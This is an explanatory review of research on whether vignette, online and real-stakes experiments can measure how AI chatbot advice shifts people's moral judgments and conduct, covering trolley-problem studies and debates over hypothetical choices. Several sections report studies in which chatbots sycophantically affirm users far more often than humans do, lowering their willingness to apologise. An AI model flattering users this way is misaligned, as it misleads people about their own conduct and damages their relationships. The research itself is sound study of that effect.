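# Whether vignette and online studies can measure how AI shifts human morality

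## What counts as a shift in morality, and how studies try to detect one

People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude moral questions as well as practical ones. Since the early 2020s, psychologists and economists have run experiments to find out whether the chatbots' answers change how people judge and treat each other. Most of these experiments run online and take only minutes, and many use vignettes, which are short written scenarios that participants read and judge. Whether such experiments can measure a change in someone's morality depends partly on what counts as a change.

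Mira cancels on a friend's birthday dinner an hour before it starts. The friend calls her selfish, and a week later they are still not speaking. Mira describes this to a chatbot and asks who was in the wrong. The chatbot replies that she had every right to put herself first.

That reply could change her moral judgment, which is whether she thinks cancelling was wrong, and how wrong. It could change her moral intention, which is what she says she will do, such as apologise. It could change her moral conduct, such as whether she actually rings the friend when doing so hurts her pride. Over months, it could also change her moral values, which are the standards she holds across situations, such as how much she thinks friends owe each other when a promise becomes inconvenient.

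### Why one change need not bring the next

Mira may decide that she was right but apologise anyway to keep the friend, or decide that she was wrong but be too ashamed to call. She may intend to apologise and never find the moment. If she never apologises, we learn little about her standards, which she might apply as usual to her next quarrel. Her verdict can also change without any change in her values. If the chatbot asks whether the friend has ever cancelled on her, and Mira remembers two occasions, she may reach a different verdict by applying the same standard to more facts.

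Nor is every shift a corruption. Someone who blames herself for everything may judge more accurately after a reassuring reply.

A study can find a larger shift in moral judgment than in intention. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 Americans discuss a real past quarrel with either a sycophantic AI, which affirmed them whether or not this was warranted, or an AI that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the other group did, but only 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Among the letters participants wrote to the other person, about 75% included an apology or an admission of fault after the disapproving AI, compared with 50% after the sycophantic one. Writing an apology is closer to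 conduct than rating an intention on a scale, but not as close as sending one.

An adviser can make a strong impression without changing behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT or another participant, while others had no adviser. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no adviser, differences small enough to be due to chance. When AI and human advisers suggested a sum, they suggested nearly the same one, about £36, so their advice gave participants little reason to donate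 different amounts. The result therefore does not show that behaviour resists AI advice in general.

Neither experiment followed people for months, so neither bears on values. What people say they have done falls between intention and conduct. For example, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI over time, cites evidence that people report following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Such reports are better evidence than people's forecasts of what they will do, but they still rely on the person's own account.

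### Where the worry came from, and how many people it concerns

By 2021, before ChatGPT was released, behavioural scientists had described four roles in which a machine might corrupt people: a role model they imitate, an adviser, a partner in wrongdoing, and a delegate that acts unethically on their behalf. The evidence at that point suggested that, on a single occasion, an AI adviser corrupted people about as much as a human one did. The difference was scale, since one AI system can advise millions of people. Much of the research relied on hypothetical scenarios and self-reports, and there were already calls for experiments on actual behaviour.

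Many people now have a chatbot adviser like Mira's. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, Elon University, 2026) found that 27% of internet-using US adults have social interactions with AI. Of those users, 26% had explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with it, and 31% had explored major family issues such as whether to have children. These shares work out to roughly 7% and 8% of internet-using adults.

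Logs of actual use suggest a smaller share of a very large total. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled about 639,000 conversations with Claude and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance. Relationships made up 12% of those requests, or some 4,500 conversations, which is seven in every thousand sampled. These figures do not conflict with the surveys, because the surveys count people who have ever done something, while the logs count conversations.

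To learn how conversations with an AI affect people, researchers need to vary the advice and compare the results. Counting conversations does not measure those effects, and Anthropic says explicitly that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

### Turning the quarrel into a measurement

Instead of studying Mira, a psychologist using vignettes would describe the quarrel in a paragraph and ask several hundred strangers to imagine being the person who cancelled. Half of them, chosen at random, would read an affirming reply from a chatbot, and the other half would read a critical one. They would all then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how likely they would be to apologise. Everyone would respond to the same quarrel, and the study would record the judgments and intentions they report while imagining themselves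 in it.

In a live conversation study, participants discuss a quarrel of their own with an AI that the researcher has set up to affirm or challenge them. The rating questions at the end may be identical to those in a vignette study. The participants now care about the answer, but their quarrels differ, and nobody in the study has heard the other person's side.

An economist would probably replace the friendship with money. Two participants share a pot, one of them gets the chance to take more than half, and the taker talks to a chatbot before deciding how much to return. Returning money is an action, and it costs the taker something. But the other participant is a stranger in a game, and the taker may or may not treat a friend of ten years the same way.

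A field experiment is a randomised study done in people's ordinary lives or use of a product. Here the company behind a chatbot, perhaps with outside researchers, would randomly give consenting users one of two versions for some weeks and then find out which users had made up with their friends, ideally by asking the friends too. If the researchers asked the users about quite different situations months later, they could begin to tell whether the users' values had changed.

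### The published typology

In *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, the economists Alekseev and Strobel (2026) sort such designs more formally, by the kind of AI involved. An experiment is conceptual if the AI is only a label or an idea, with no working system behind it. Vignettes are the most common example. An experiment is stylised if it uses a working system that the researchers built purely for the study. If the system exists for other purposes, the experiment is quasi-natural when people encounter the AI in a controlled setting, and natural when they encounter it in the setting where people normally use it.

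Gogoll and Uhl's work on delegation is an example of a stylised experiment. Participants could hand a task affecting another person's pay either to a human or to an algorithm programmed to perform exactly as well as past humans, and they chose the human three times as often as the algorithm. A die-rolling game by Leib and colleagues is an example of a quasi-natural experiment. People read advice from a language model or from a person and then had the chance to lie for money.

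Alekseev and Strobel also rate a typical experiment of each type from one to four on four features. Naturalness is how closely the AI and its setting resemble those outside the study. Control is how much the researchers can shape the AI, feasibility is how easily they can run and repeat the experiment, and scope is how broad a question it can address.

| Type | A version of Mira's case | Naturalness | Control | Feasibility | Scope |
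|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Strangers imagine the quarrel and a chatbot's verdict on it | 1 | n/a | 4 | 4 |
| Stylised | A simple program written for the study advises the taker in the money game | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quasi-natural | Participants discuss their own quarrel with a commercial chatbot in an online study | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Natural | A company varies its chatbot's advice among its ordinary users | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

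Alekseev and Strobel insist that the order is not a ranking of quality, and that the type should fit the question. That seems right, but the typology has a larger limitation for the present dispute, which is that it sorts experiments by how real the AI is, while most of the disagreement is about how real the choice is. Cheng and colleagues' live chats and Maier and colleagues' lottery both count as quasi-natural, though one ends in a rating and the other in a payment. Alekseev and Strobel also classify as quasi-natural an experiment in which doctors and medical students used a real hospital system to help them make discharge decisions from patient charts, although no patient's care depended on the result. In some vignette studies, the quarrel is imaginary but a real AI system wrote the reply, so "conceptual" describes only half of the design. Readers therefore need to judge the realism of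 the AI and the realism of the decision separately.

### Validity and comparators

Internal validity is how far a study shows that the treatment, and nothing else, caused the difference it found. If people who already think themselves blameless seek out flattering chatbots, comparing them with users of blunter chatbots reveals little about the effect of flattery. Assigning the chatbots at random removes this problem. External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings, times and measures. For example, an effect found among American adults recalling an old quarrel may not appear in a Korean teenager in the middle of a new one. Construct validity is how far a measure captures what it claims to measure. A rating of "likelihood of apologising" has construct validity only if people who choose 6 are more likely to apologise than those who choose 2.

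A demand effect is a change in answers that happens because participants guess what the researcher expects. For example, a participant might notice that the chatbot is unusually flattering, work out the hypothesis, and report feeling in the right in order to fit it.

Researchers have to trade some of these off against each other. *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, a perspective paper on method, criticizes psychology and neuroscience for long putting internal validity ahead of finding out whether their models of moral thinking hold outside the laboratory. It argues that this is an especially serious problem for morality, because other people and local culture shape moral decisions so much. A paragraph-long version of Mira's quarrel, for example, leaves out its history and the mutual friends involved.

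The comparator is the condition against which a study measures an AI's effect. For Mira, it might be a more critical chatbot, a sensible human friend, or no advice at all. A developer deciding which of two chatbots to release can compare them with each other, but finding out whether Mira would have been better off keeping the matter to herself requires a comparison with no advice. Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming AI with a disapproving one. They had no neutral condition because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Their 1.03-point difference is therefore between two kinds of advice, and the design cannot show how much of it, if any, came from the affirming AI raising scores or from the disapproving AI lowering them.

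Studies that compare AI with humans must also choose suitable humans for the comparison. Cheng and colleagues report that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Maier and colleagues object that the human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where arguing is the norm. Cheng and colleagues say, however, that their results on Reddit's moral disputes held up when they used judgments from paid online workers instead. Maier and colleagues still found a gap when they used ordinary participants as advisers, with 87% of the AI advisers affirming the person's plan, compared with 47% of the humans.

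### One effect size, worked through

Studies use different scales, so a point on a seven-point rating is hard to compare with a pound given to charity. Cohen's d puts results on a common scale by dividing the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average. If Mira's group scored half a standard deviation higher than the other group on "I was in the right", d would be 0.5. By a loose convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

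The live-chat experiment on quarrels provides enough information to estimate d. The difference in judgment was 1.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.26. The interval spans about 2 × 1.96 standard errors, and the 800 participants make two groups of about 400.

- Standard error: (1.26 − 0.81) / 3.92 ≈ 0.115
- Standard deviation: 0.115 / √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 1.63
- Cohen's d: 1.03 / 1.63 ≈ 0.63

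If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a d of 0.63 means that a random person from the sycophantic group would rate themselves more in the right than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. For willingness to repair, d is about 0.26, which corresponds to 57%.

In the lottery experiment, Maier and colleagues report that people found the AI more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92). Donations differed by £2.50 between the AI and human adviser groups, against a standard deviation of roughly £24, so d is about 0.1. A study could therefore have reported a large effect of AI advisers or almost none, depending on whether it measured only trust or only donations.

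### Four positions

Researchers who defend online scenarios hold that random assignment and a well-written vignette are enough to detect a real effect on moral judgment, cheaply and repeatedly. Sceptics of hypothetical answers reply that what people say about an imagined quarrel is poor evidence of what they would do in a real one. Researchers who run experiments with real stakes argue that conclusions about conduct require participants to gain or lose something by their choices. Advocates of long studies of real use think the most important question is how people change when they consult an AI about their own lives for months, which a single session of any kind can't answer.

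## The case for scenario experiments run online

Defenders of online scenario experiments start with random assignment. When chance decides which AI reply each participant reads, the groups are alike on average in age, politics, kindness and everything else. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the reply caused the difference.

Such experiments are also cheap. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, paid each participant $1.25 for about five minutes, or about $2,300 for all 1,851 recruits, and collected all the answers in one day. Large samples matter because small groups can differ by chance alone. A share near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points in a group of 100 people and about five in a group of 400.

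A written scenario lets researchers change one thing at a time. They can show two groups identical advice and tell one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a person. Outside the experiment, a chatbot and a friend would also differ in tone, patience and how much they say, and researchers couldn't tell which difference had mattered.

Finally, defenders argue that judgments of described cases matter in themselves. Mutual friends who hear about Mira's quarrel with her friend will decide who was in the wrong and perhaps stop inviting one of them. Jurors judge events they did not see, and voters judge prison or asylum policies that they know mainly from descriptions. These people form the same kind of judgment as a participant reading a vignette. If an AI changes such judgments, that is important even if the people making them don't change their own conduct. Defenders can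 therefore accept that hypothetical answers may predict conduct badly, as an experiment with real electric shocks to mice suggested, and still think vignette studies are worth running.

This premise supports some vignettes better than others. Jurors hear both sides and argue before they decide, and the mutual friends have known Mira for years. A paragraph about a cancelled dinner resembles what those friends would hear, but most of the best-known experiments on AI advice use runaway trolleys, which hardly anyone ever has to judge.

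### ChatGPT's advice about the bridge

Krügel and colleagues ran their first experiment three weeks after ChatGPT's release. They asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments both for and against. Each participant read one of six such answers, then judged a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor".

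People usually approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger off the bridge. The advice reversed the majority judgment about pushing the stranger. It also shifted judgments about diverting the trolley, though the statistical evidence for that shift was weaker.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a preregistered follow-up by the same team, run in May 2023 with 1,269 people. The team used only the bridge dilemma and gave half the participants advice with all the arguments removed. By then ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and declined to take a side, so they reused its answers from December. The table shows the share of participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

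| Experiment and named adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| First, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Follow-up, moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| Follow-up, moral adviser, no reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 |

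Removing the reasons made no detectable difference, and naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT influences people about as much as a moral adviser does, but their results are also consistent with a modest human advantage. When the advice came with reasons, the gap was 17 points smaller for ChatGPT in the first experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and 14 points smaller in the follow-up.

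Neither experiment included a group without advice, so the gaps, like Cheng and colleagues' result, are differences between two opposite kinds of advice.

The size of the gaps also depends on whom the researchers counted. After the first experiment, they asked participants who had advised them and what the advice was, and kept only the 767 people (41%) who got both right. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but excluding people for reasons connected with the advice can make the groups differ. Even if each group lost the same share of people, the results describe only those who took in the advice. If the advice had no effect on anyone else, ChatGPT's gap of 38 points would shrink to about 16 across everyone recruited, which would still be a real effect.

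### Whether people notice the influence

In the first experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and overall that figure may be about right. If advice in each direction pulled people away from some middle position, the 38-point gap between the groups means that an average of 19% of people in each group changed their answer. That is close to the 20% who said they would have judged differently.

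The better evidence comes from asking participants what they would have thought without the advice. The advice was assigned at random, so the groups' answers should have matched if participants could discount its effect. Instead, those who had read advice to sacrifice one person were still more likely to say they would have favoured the sacrifice anyway. People therefore seem to mistake the advice for their own view, at least in part. They also trusted others' independence less than their own, estimating that only 67% of other participants would have judged the same without advice.

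### Four more experiments, with smaller effects

The largest set of tests since then is in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation from Regensburg (Wolff, 2026). It reports four online studies in German, mostly with students. The first had 1,168 participants and nine dilemmas, one of which Wolff dropped because nearly everyone gave the same answer. Participants read advice credited to an AI or a human expert, or received no advice. The advice was either deontological, upholding a moral rule such as not killing whatever the consequences, or utilitarian, recommending whatever would do the most good overall.

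Deontological advice made people more likely to choose the deontological option, but utilitarian advice had no reliable effect. Wolff reports odds ratios of 1.75 for deontological advice from the AI and 1.78 for the same advice from the human. In a typical dilemma, this means about 42% of people chose the deontological option without advice, compared with 56% or 57% after deontological advice. After utilitarian advice, the share was 42% or 44%.

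Wolff suggests that the reasons given for utilitarian advice drew attention to the harm it involved and so put people off. The bridge experiments fit this explanation poorly, because a large majority of people given utilitarian advice favoured pushing a man to his death. Removing the reasons from the advice raised that majority by only three to seven points, which could be chance. The choice of dilemmas is another possible explanation. Two of the eight that Wolff analysed were deliberately non-moral, one of them about whether to take a train or a bus, and it is hard to say what makes either choice deontological.

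Participants followed the AI's advice 55% of the time and the human's 54%. The adviser recommended one of two options at random, so people who ignored the advice would still have matched it about half the time. A rate of 55% corresponds to a gap of about ten points between people given opposite advice, far below the gaps on the bridge. But Wolff's participants faced a series of dilemmas instead of one, and Wolff did not exclude those who had missed the advice. If the first bridge experiment had counted all its recruits, it might have found a gap of 16 points, which is fairly close to Wolff's.

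The second study moved closer to Mira's situation. Its 754 participants judged everyday conflicts between helping someone and suiting oneself, with advice from an AI or from the supposed majority in a survey. Converted from Wolff's odds ratios, the results for a typical dilemma are:

- without advice, 37% chose the selfish option
- after advice to be generous, 31% did so if it came from the AI and 27% if it came from the survey
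- after advice to be selfish, about 50% did so with the AI and 47% with the survey

Here advice worked in both directions, so advice that goes against a moral norm can succeed, even though utilitarian advice failed in the first study. Some people took part in both halves of this study, and when Wolff removed them, the effect of the AI's generous advice fell just short of significance.

In the third study, 361 people read advice from an AI and from a human about the same dilemma. When the two agreed, their advice moved answers by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. When they disagreed, participants sided with each about equally often. This design is a harder test of whether people prefer human advice, because participants saw advice from both and Wolff excluded anyone who confused which adviser had said what.

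The fourth study had 358 participants make a choice before reading the advice. When the advice opposed their choice, 13.1% switched if it came from the AI and 16.7% if it came from a human. Wolff argues that many others moved towards the advice without switching, because answers on a sliding scale differed sharply depending on the advice. But that analysis covers only cases where the advice contradicted the first choice, so everyone advised to be generous had just chosen to be selfish, and vice versa. The two groups would have differed on the scale even if nobody had read the advice. Wolff did not measure participants on the scale before they read the advice, so the study cannot show how far anyone moved.

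### What the comparison with humans compares

The human adviser in these experiments was presented as a moral expert, a survey majority, a previous participant or a face in a photograph. None had a clear advantage over the AI, so the similarity probably does not depend on one way of presenting the human.

But ChatGPT wrote the advice in every case, so the experiments show only that people respond similarly to the same advice whether it is attributed to a human or an AI. They don't show that human and AI advisers have the same effect, because the two may recommend different things when they write their own replies. Maier and colleagues, for instance, found that AI advisers affirmed people's plans far more often than human advisers did. An experiment that uses the same text for both can't measure the effect of that difference.

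The lack of a significant difference does not prove that two advisers are equally persuasive. In Wolff's fourth study, advice to be generous changed the minds of 34.6% of those who heard it from a human and 24.5% of those who heard it from the AI. With only about 50 cases for each adviser, the ten-point gap could be chance or a real human advantage.

### A conformity experiment with an ambiguous score

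Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared an AI with a human crowd. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which many participants went along with groups of actors who gave obviously wrong answers about the length of a line.

The study divided 165 participants in Russia into four groups of about 41. A control group judged 18 dilemmas from the trolley family without influence. A second group judged them on a video call with six actors who gave scripted answers. A third heard answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI but was actually an assistant playing recordings of a robotic voice. A fourth heard the same kind of voice give answers with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right.

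Venerina and colleagues report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the crowd did, and that the AI that gave none influenced them less. They based this on a score for how far each person's answers lay from the control group's, and treated a lower score as more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the crowd, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none.

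By the researchers' own definition, a lower score should mean less influence. Suppose the control group rates an act 2 out of 5 and the script rates it 5. A participant who ignores the script and answers 2 scores zero, while one who follows it and answers 5 scores three. Under this definition the results reverse, and the AI that gave no reasons influenced people most. The researchers may have actually measured distance from the scripted answers and described the score wrongly. Their interviews fit that explanation, because people who had heard the AI without reasons tended to dismiss it, and one called it "a soulless machine". The researchers also define a simpler measure, the share of scripted answers each participant agreed with. Results for that measure would settle the matter, but they report only the ambiguous score.

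The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reasons make an AI more persuasive, especially since a preregistered experiment with 1,269 participants found no such effect. Another result does not depend on the score. Participants gave each answer aloud and then wrote one down privately. With the human crowd, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. To please the crowd, participants seem to have said things they did not believe, and they seem to have felt little need to please the AI. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI with reasons changed people's real opinions, but spoken and written answers would also match if it had changed no one's opinion.

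### What remains specific to AI

If people follow the same advice from a human just as readily, these experiments may have little to do with AI, as Krügel and colleagues largely accept. They think that people were already open to moral influence, and that chatbots make the problem worse by giving everyone constant access to an adviser. Wolff adds that AI systems may soon offer such advice unasked, for example by suggesting which obligation to honour first, and that a few companies decide what the systems recommend.

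Uniformity may matter more than either. In the follow-up, 70% approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT recommended it with reasons, and 27% approved after it advised against it. If a chatbot gave each answer to half its users, about 48% of them would approve overall. If it gave everyone the first answer, 70% would. The effect on each person is the same in both cases, but an inconsistent chatbot's effects mostly cancel out across the population. Human advisers are more like the inconsistent chatbot, because they disagree with each other, as Mira's friends do. So the inconsistency that Krügel and colleagues criticised in early ChatGPT would have limited its influence on public opinion, and a more consistent successor could have more influence.

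The experiments show every participant advice that takes a side, so they measure the effect of reading it. Estimating the effect on a society would also require information the experiments don't provide: how many people ask AI for advice, how often it takes a side, whether it takes the same side with everyone, and whose advice it replaces.

### A changed view or a way out

People who followed the advice may not have changed their moral views. Krügel and colleagues suggest that facing a dilemma is unpleasant and that advice offers "a cheap way to escape" from it. The published version of the follow-up, *Justification optional*, says only that advice might offer an easy way out.

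Krügel and colleagues think that participants followed ChatGPT's advice because they wanted a way out of the dilemma, not because an argument persuaded them. Their main evidence is that participants rated advice with reasons as more plausible but followed it no more often. Those who followed ChatGPT also rated its advice as more plausible than others rated the same words from a moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues think that these participants followed the advice first and then looked for a justification, and that they credited the advice itself because a chatbot has little moral authority. They reject the alternative, that ChatGPT's name made the advice seem more plausible and so easier to follow, because random assignment had made the groups alike. But the groups still saw different names, which could have changed how the same words came across. The finding about reasons is stronger support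 for their view.

Wolff's fourth study also fits the idea that people want to escape having to choose. Participants who had already chosen no longer had a decision to escape, and few of them changed their choice.

Other results fit less well with the idea that people follow advice to escape a moral dilemma. If they did, they should follow it more when the dilemma is harder, but in Wolff's first study they followed it about as often when choosing between train and bus as when deciding whether to kill someone. This looks more like a general willingness to go along with suggestions, which may partly be a demand effect. Wolff also asked how easy each decision felt, which could have tested the idea directly, but the dissertation contradicts itself on whether advice made the hardest dilemmas feel easier or less easy.

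A person's motive for following advice may matter little when their judgment takes effect immediately. A juror's vote to convict counts the same even if the juror cast it only to end an uncomfortable afternoon. The motive matters more for the claim that AI is changing people's morality, because someone who has come to believe in sacrificing one person to save five should apply that belief to the next such case. None of these experiments gave participants who had followed advice once another dilemma to judge without it.

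## The case that hypothetical answers do not reveal real conduct

Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, but no one had to act on their answer. Sceptics of hypothetical answers think this matters more than sample size or random assignment, because people may think differently about a choice when it has no consequences. If so, an experiment could measure precisely how advice changes answers to imagined cases and still reveal little about how it changes what people do.

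### Three kinds of realism

In *Revisiting External Validity* (2014), Bauman, McGraw and colleagues made this case against trolley problems and other sacrificial dilemmas, in which the only way to save a group is to harm someone else. They used an older distinction between three kinds of realism. A study has experimental realism if participants take it seriously, mundane realism if its events resemble everyday life, and psychological realism if it engages the same mental processes as the situations it is meant to represent. They argued that trolley problems do badly on all three, and ran a small study on each.

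One study of experimental realism gave 84 undergraduates either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem. About 63% found the bridge version at least a little funny, compared with 33% for the switch version. People tend not to take funny situations seriously, so someone amused by the stranger's fall has probably stopped weighing his death.

223 online workers rated the mundane realism of several scenarios, or how closely they resemble everyday life, on a seven-point scale. The bridge version of the trolley problem averaged 3.5 and the switch version 3.9. An older textbook case, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife, averaged 4.8, and short scenarios about abortion and gay marriage averaged about 6.5.

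The more strongly people hold a moral conviction, the less they want a friend, colleague or in-law who disagrees. The study of psychological realism looked for this known pattern among 48 people asked about trolley problems, and it appeared only in those who found the scenarios relatively realistic. The sample was very small, and the result for the switch scenario only just reached statistical significance. But Bauman and colleagues regard psychological realism as the kind of realism every experiment needs. They point out that nobody would study insects to learn about human bones, but geneticists can learn about humans from fruit flies because DNA works in the same way in both.

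Asking participants whether they took a scenario seriously helps only partly. Bauman and colleagues describe two earlier trolley experiments in which researchers excluded participants who admitted they had not taken the scenario seriously, 5% in one experiment and 12% in the other. Doubts about whether pushing the man or flipping the switch would work still affected the remaining participants' answers.

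This criticism applies to some AI studies much more than others. The experiments on ChatGPT's advice about the bridge used the scenario that Bauman and colleagues' participants found funnier and less believable. Wolff's everyday conflicts have far more mundane realism, and Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed quarrels they had actually had. Bauman and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using scenarios, but choose realistic ones, such as layoffs or scarce medical treatment, and use several kinds instead of one. They observed no one making a real choice, so they did not show that people act differently from how they answer.

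### Five mice or one

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared students' answers to hypothetical dilemmas with their behavior in the laboratory. First, 208 Belgian students rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in ten trolley-style dilemmas and filled in questionnaires on traits such as empathy and psychopathy. One to two weeks later, they came to the laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. Before starting a 20-second timer, the experimenter explained that when it ran out, the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead.

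The shocks were fake, and no mouse was harmed. The choice was put to 192 students in the laboratory, while another 83 read a description of the same set-up and said what they would do. Of those who only imagined the choice, 34% said they would not press the button, but 16% of the laboratory group left it unpressed.

The ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what students said about the imagined mice, but not what they did about the real ones. None of the personality measures predicted the real choice either. However, students who had approved of sacrifice in the dilemmas felt less discomfort and had fewer doubts about their decision, and if they pressed the button, they pressed it sooner.

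Some features of the design may have made the real choice look less predictable than it was. The comparison group imagined the choice about the mice after rating the ten dilemmas, apparently in the same sitting, while the laboratory group faced the real choice a week or two after rating them. People are probably more consistent within one sitting than across a week or two, whether or not the mice are real. Only about 30 students held back in the laboratory, which left little variation to predict.

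It is also unclear how real the choice felt. On average, students said afterwards that they had been 55% sure no shock would come. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, suspected that participants had doubted the shocks, because Stanley Milgram's experiments with fake shocks are so well known, and asked whether the participants or the experimenters had been deceived. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that they had measured these suspicions and that accounting for them changed none of the results. Only 12 students had been certain that the shocks were fake, and average discomfort was 5.3 out of 7. Still, someone who thinks there is an even chance that the shock is fake is making a choice somewhere between a real and an imagined one.

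### Whether the dilemmas failed to predict the choice

Colman and colleagues' paper was one of four commentaries on the mouse experiment. In another, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out a statistical mistake. Bostyn and colleagues had found that dilemma ratings were significantly linked to imagined choices but not to real ones, which does not show that the two links differ. The odds ratios were 2.14 for imagined choices and 1.35 for real ones, where 1 would mean no link. When Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly, it was well within the range of chance (p = 0.32). A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the data, favoured "no difference" by about 3.5 to 1.

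Bostyn and Roets conceded that this was the right test and that their study was too small for it, with less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They added that another Bayes factor from the same data slightly favoured a stronger link for imagined choices over no difference, by about 1.5 to 1. Neither calculation is strong evidence. Both sides accept that more people pressed the real button than said they would press the imaginary one.

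Participants had rated sacrificing and refusing to sacrifice separately. Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed these ratings by subtracting one from the other to get each person's overall preference. This measure predicted the real choice weakly (p = 0.077), and their Bayes factor favoured neither a link nor its absence. Bostyn and Roets objected that subtraction discards information, and said that a small effect would hardly change their conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value. They seem right about predicting individuals.

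But Plunkett and Greene also argue that trolley problems are useful because the same person usually answers the switch and bridge cases differently, and that contrast reveals something about how moral thinking works. In their view, the problems were never meant to predict what individuals would do, and criticising them for failing to do so is like criticising an optical illusion because it can't tell you who has good eyesight. Their argument also applies to experiments on AI advice, which compare conditions too. Krügel and colleagues need to measure the difference between groups correctly, but they don't need to know which participants would really push someone.

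Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defend hypothetical dilemmas by arguing that hardly anyone faces such choices but everyone judges the people who do. Bostyn and Roets agree that this makes the dilemmas valuable in their own right. Defenders of vignettes make a similar argument about jurors and voters.

Later experiments found a link between answers and conduct, though not a strong one. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn's team replaced the mice with people and gave real shocks. Across two studies, 794 participants decided whether two people working with the researchers would receive a painful shock or a third would receive it instead. The abstract reports that answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" these choices. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

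Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly, and Bostyn reports that the first decision did not predict the second. This complicates the sceptics' case, because we can hardly expect a questionnaire to predict conduct much better than a real choice made a few minutes earlier. Some of the mismatch between answers and conduct may arise because conduct itself varies with details such as who has already suffered.

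Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found some consistency over a much longer period. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier. In the new task, a trolley was heading for other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and pulling a lever would divert it towards a different set. People who had always saved the greater number of lives were more likely to save the greater number of bonuses. Those who had failed to act when acting would have saved more lives were more likely to let more money be destroyed. The stakes were tiny, though, and both tasks involved a trolley on a screen. Dickinson suggests that a habit of thinking before answering may explain part of the link, in which case the link is weaker evidence about people's morals.

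### Which way the answers err

Colman and colleagues summarise an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), in which people said they would give up more money to spare someone electric shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. If people always overstated their kindness in this way, researchers could allow for it. Bauman and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that bare scenarios can produce different answers from detailed ones, so part of the error may come from how little detail a vignette gives.

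The gap between hypothetical and real sacrificial choices is not consistent. In the mouse experiment, people were readier to redirect harm than they said. Colman and colleagues had earlier found the opposite with meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch so that one child lost a meal and five others kept theirs. In the real version, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants clicked, compared with 91% and 73% who said they would in the hypothetical version. Bostyn and Roets attribute the contrast to the kind of harm. The orphanage study had itself provided the meals, so the children gained overall whatever participants chose, and the loss would happen weeks later on another continent. That may be right, but then the size and even the direction of the error depend on the case.

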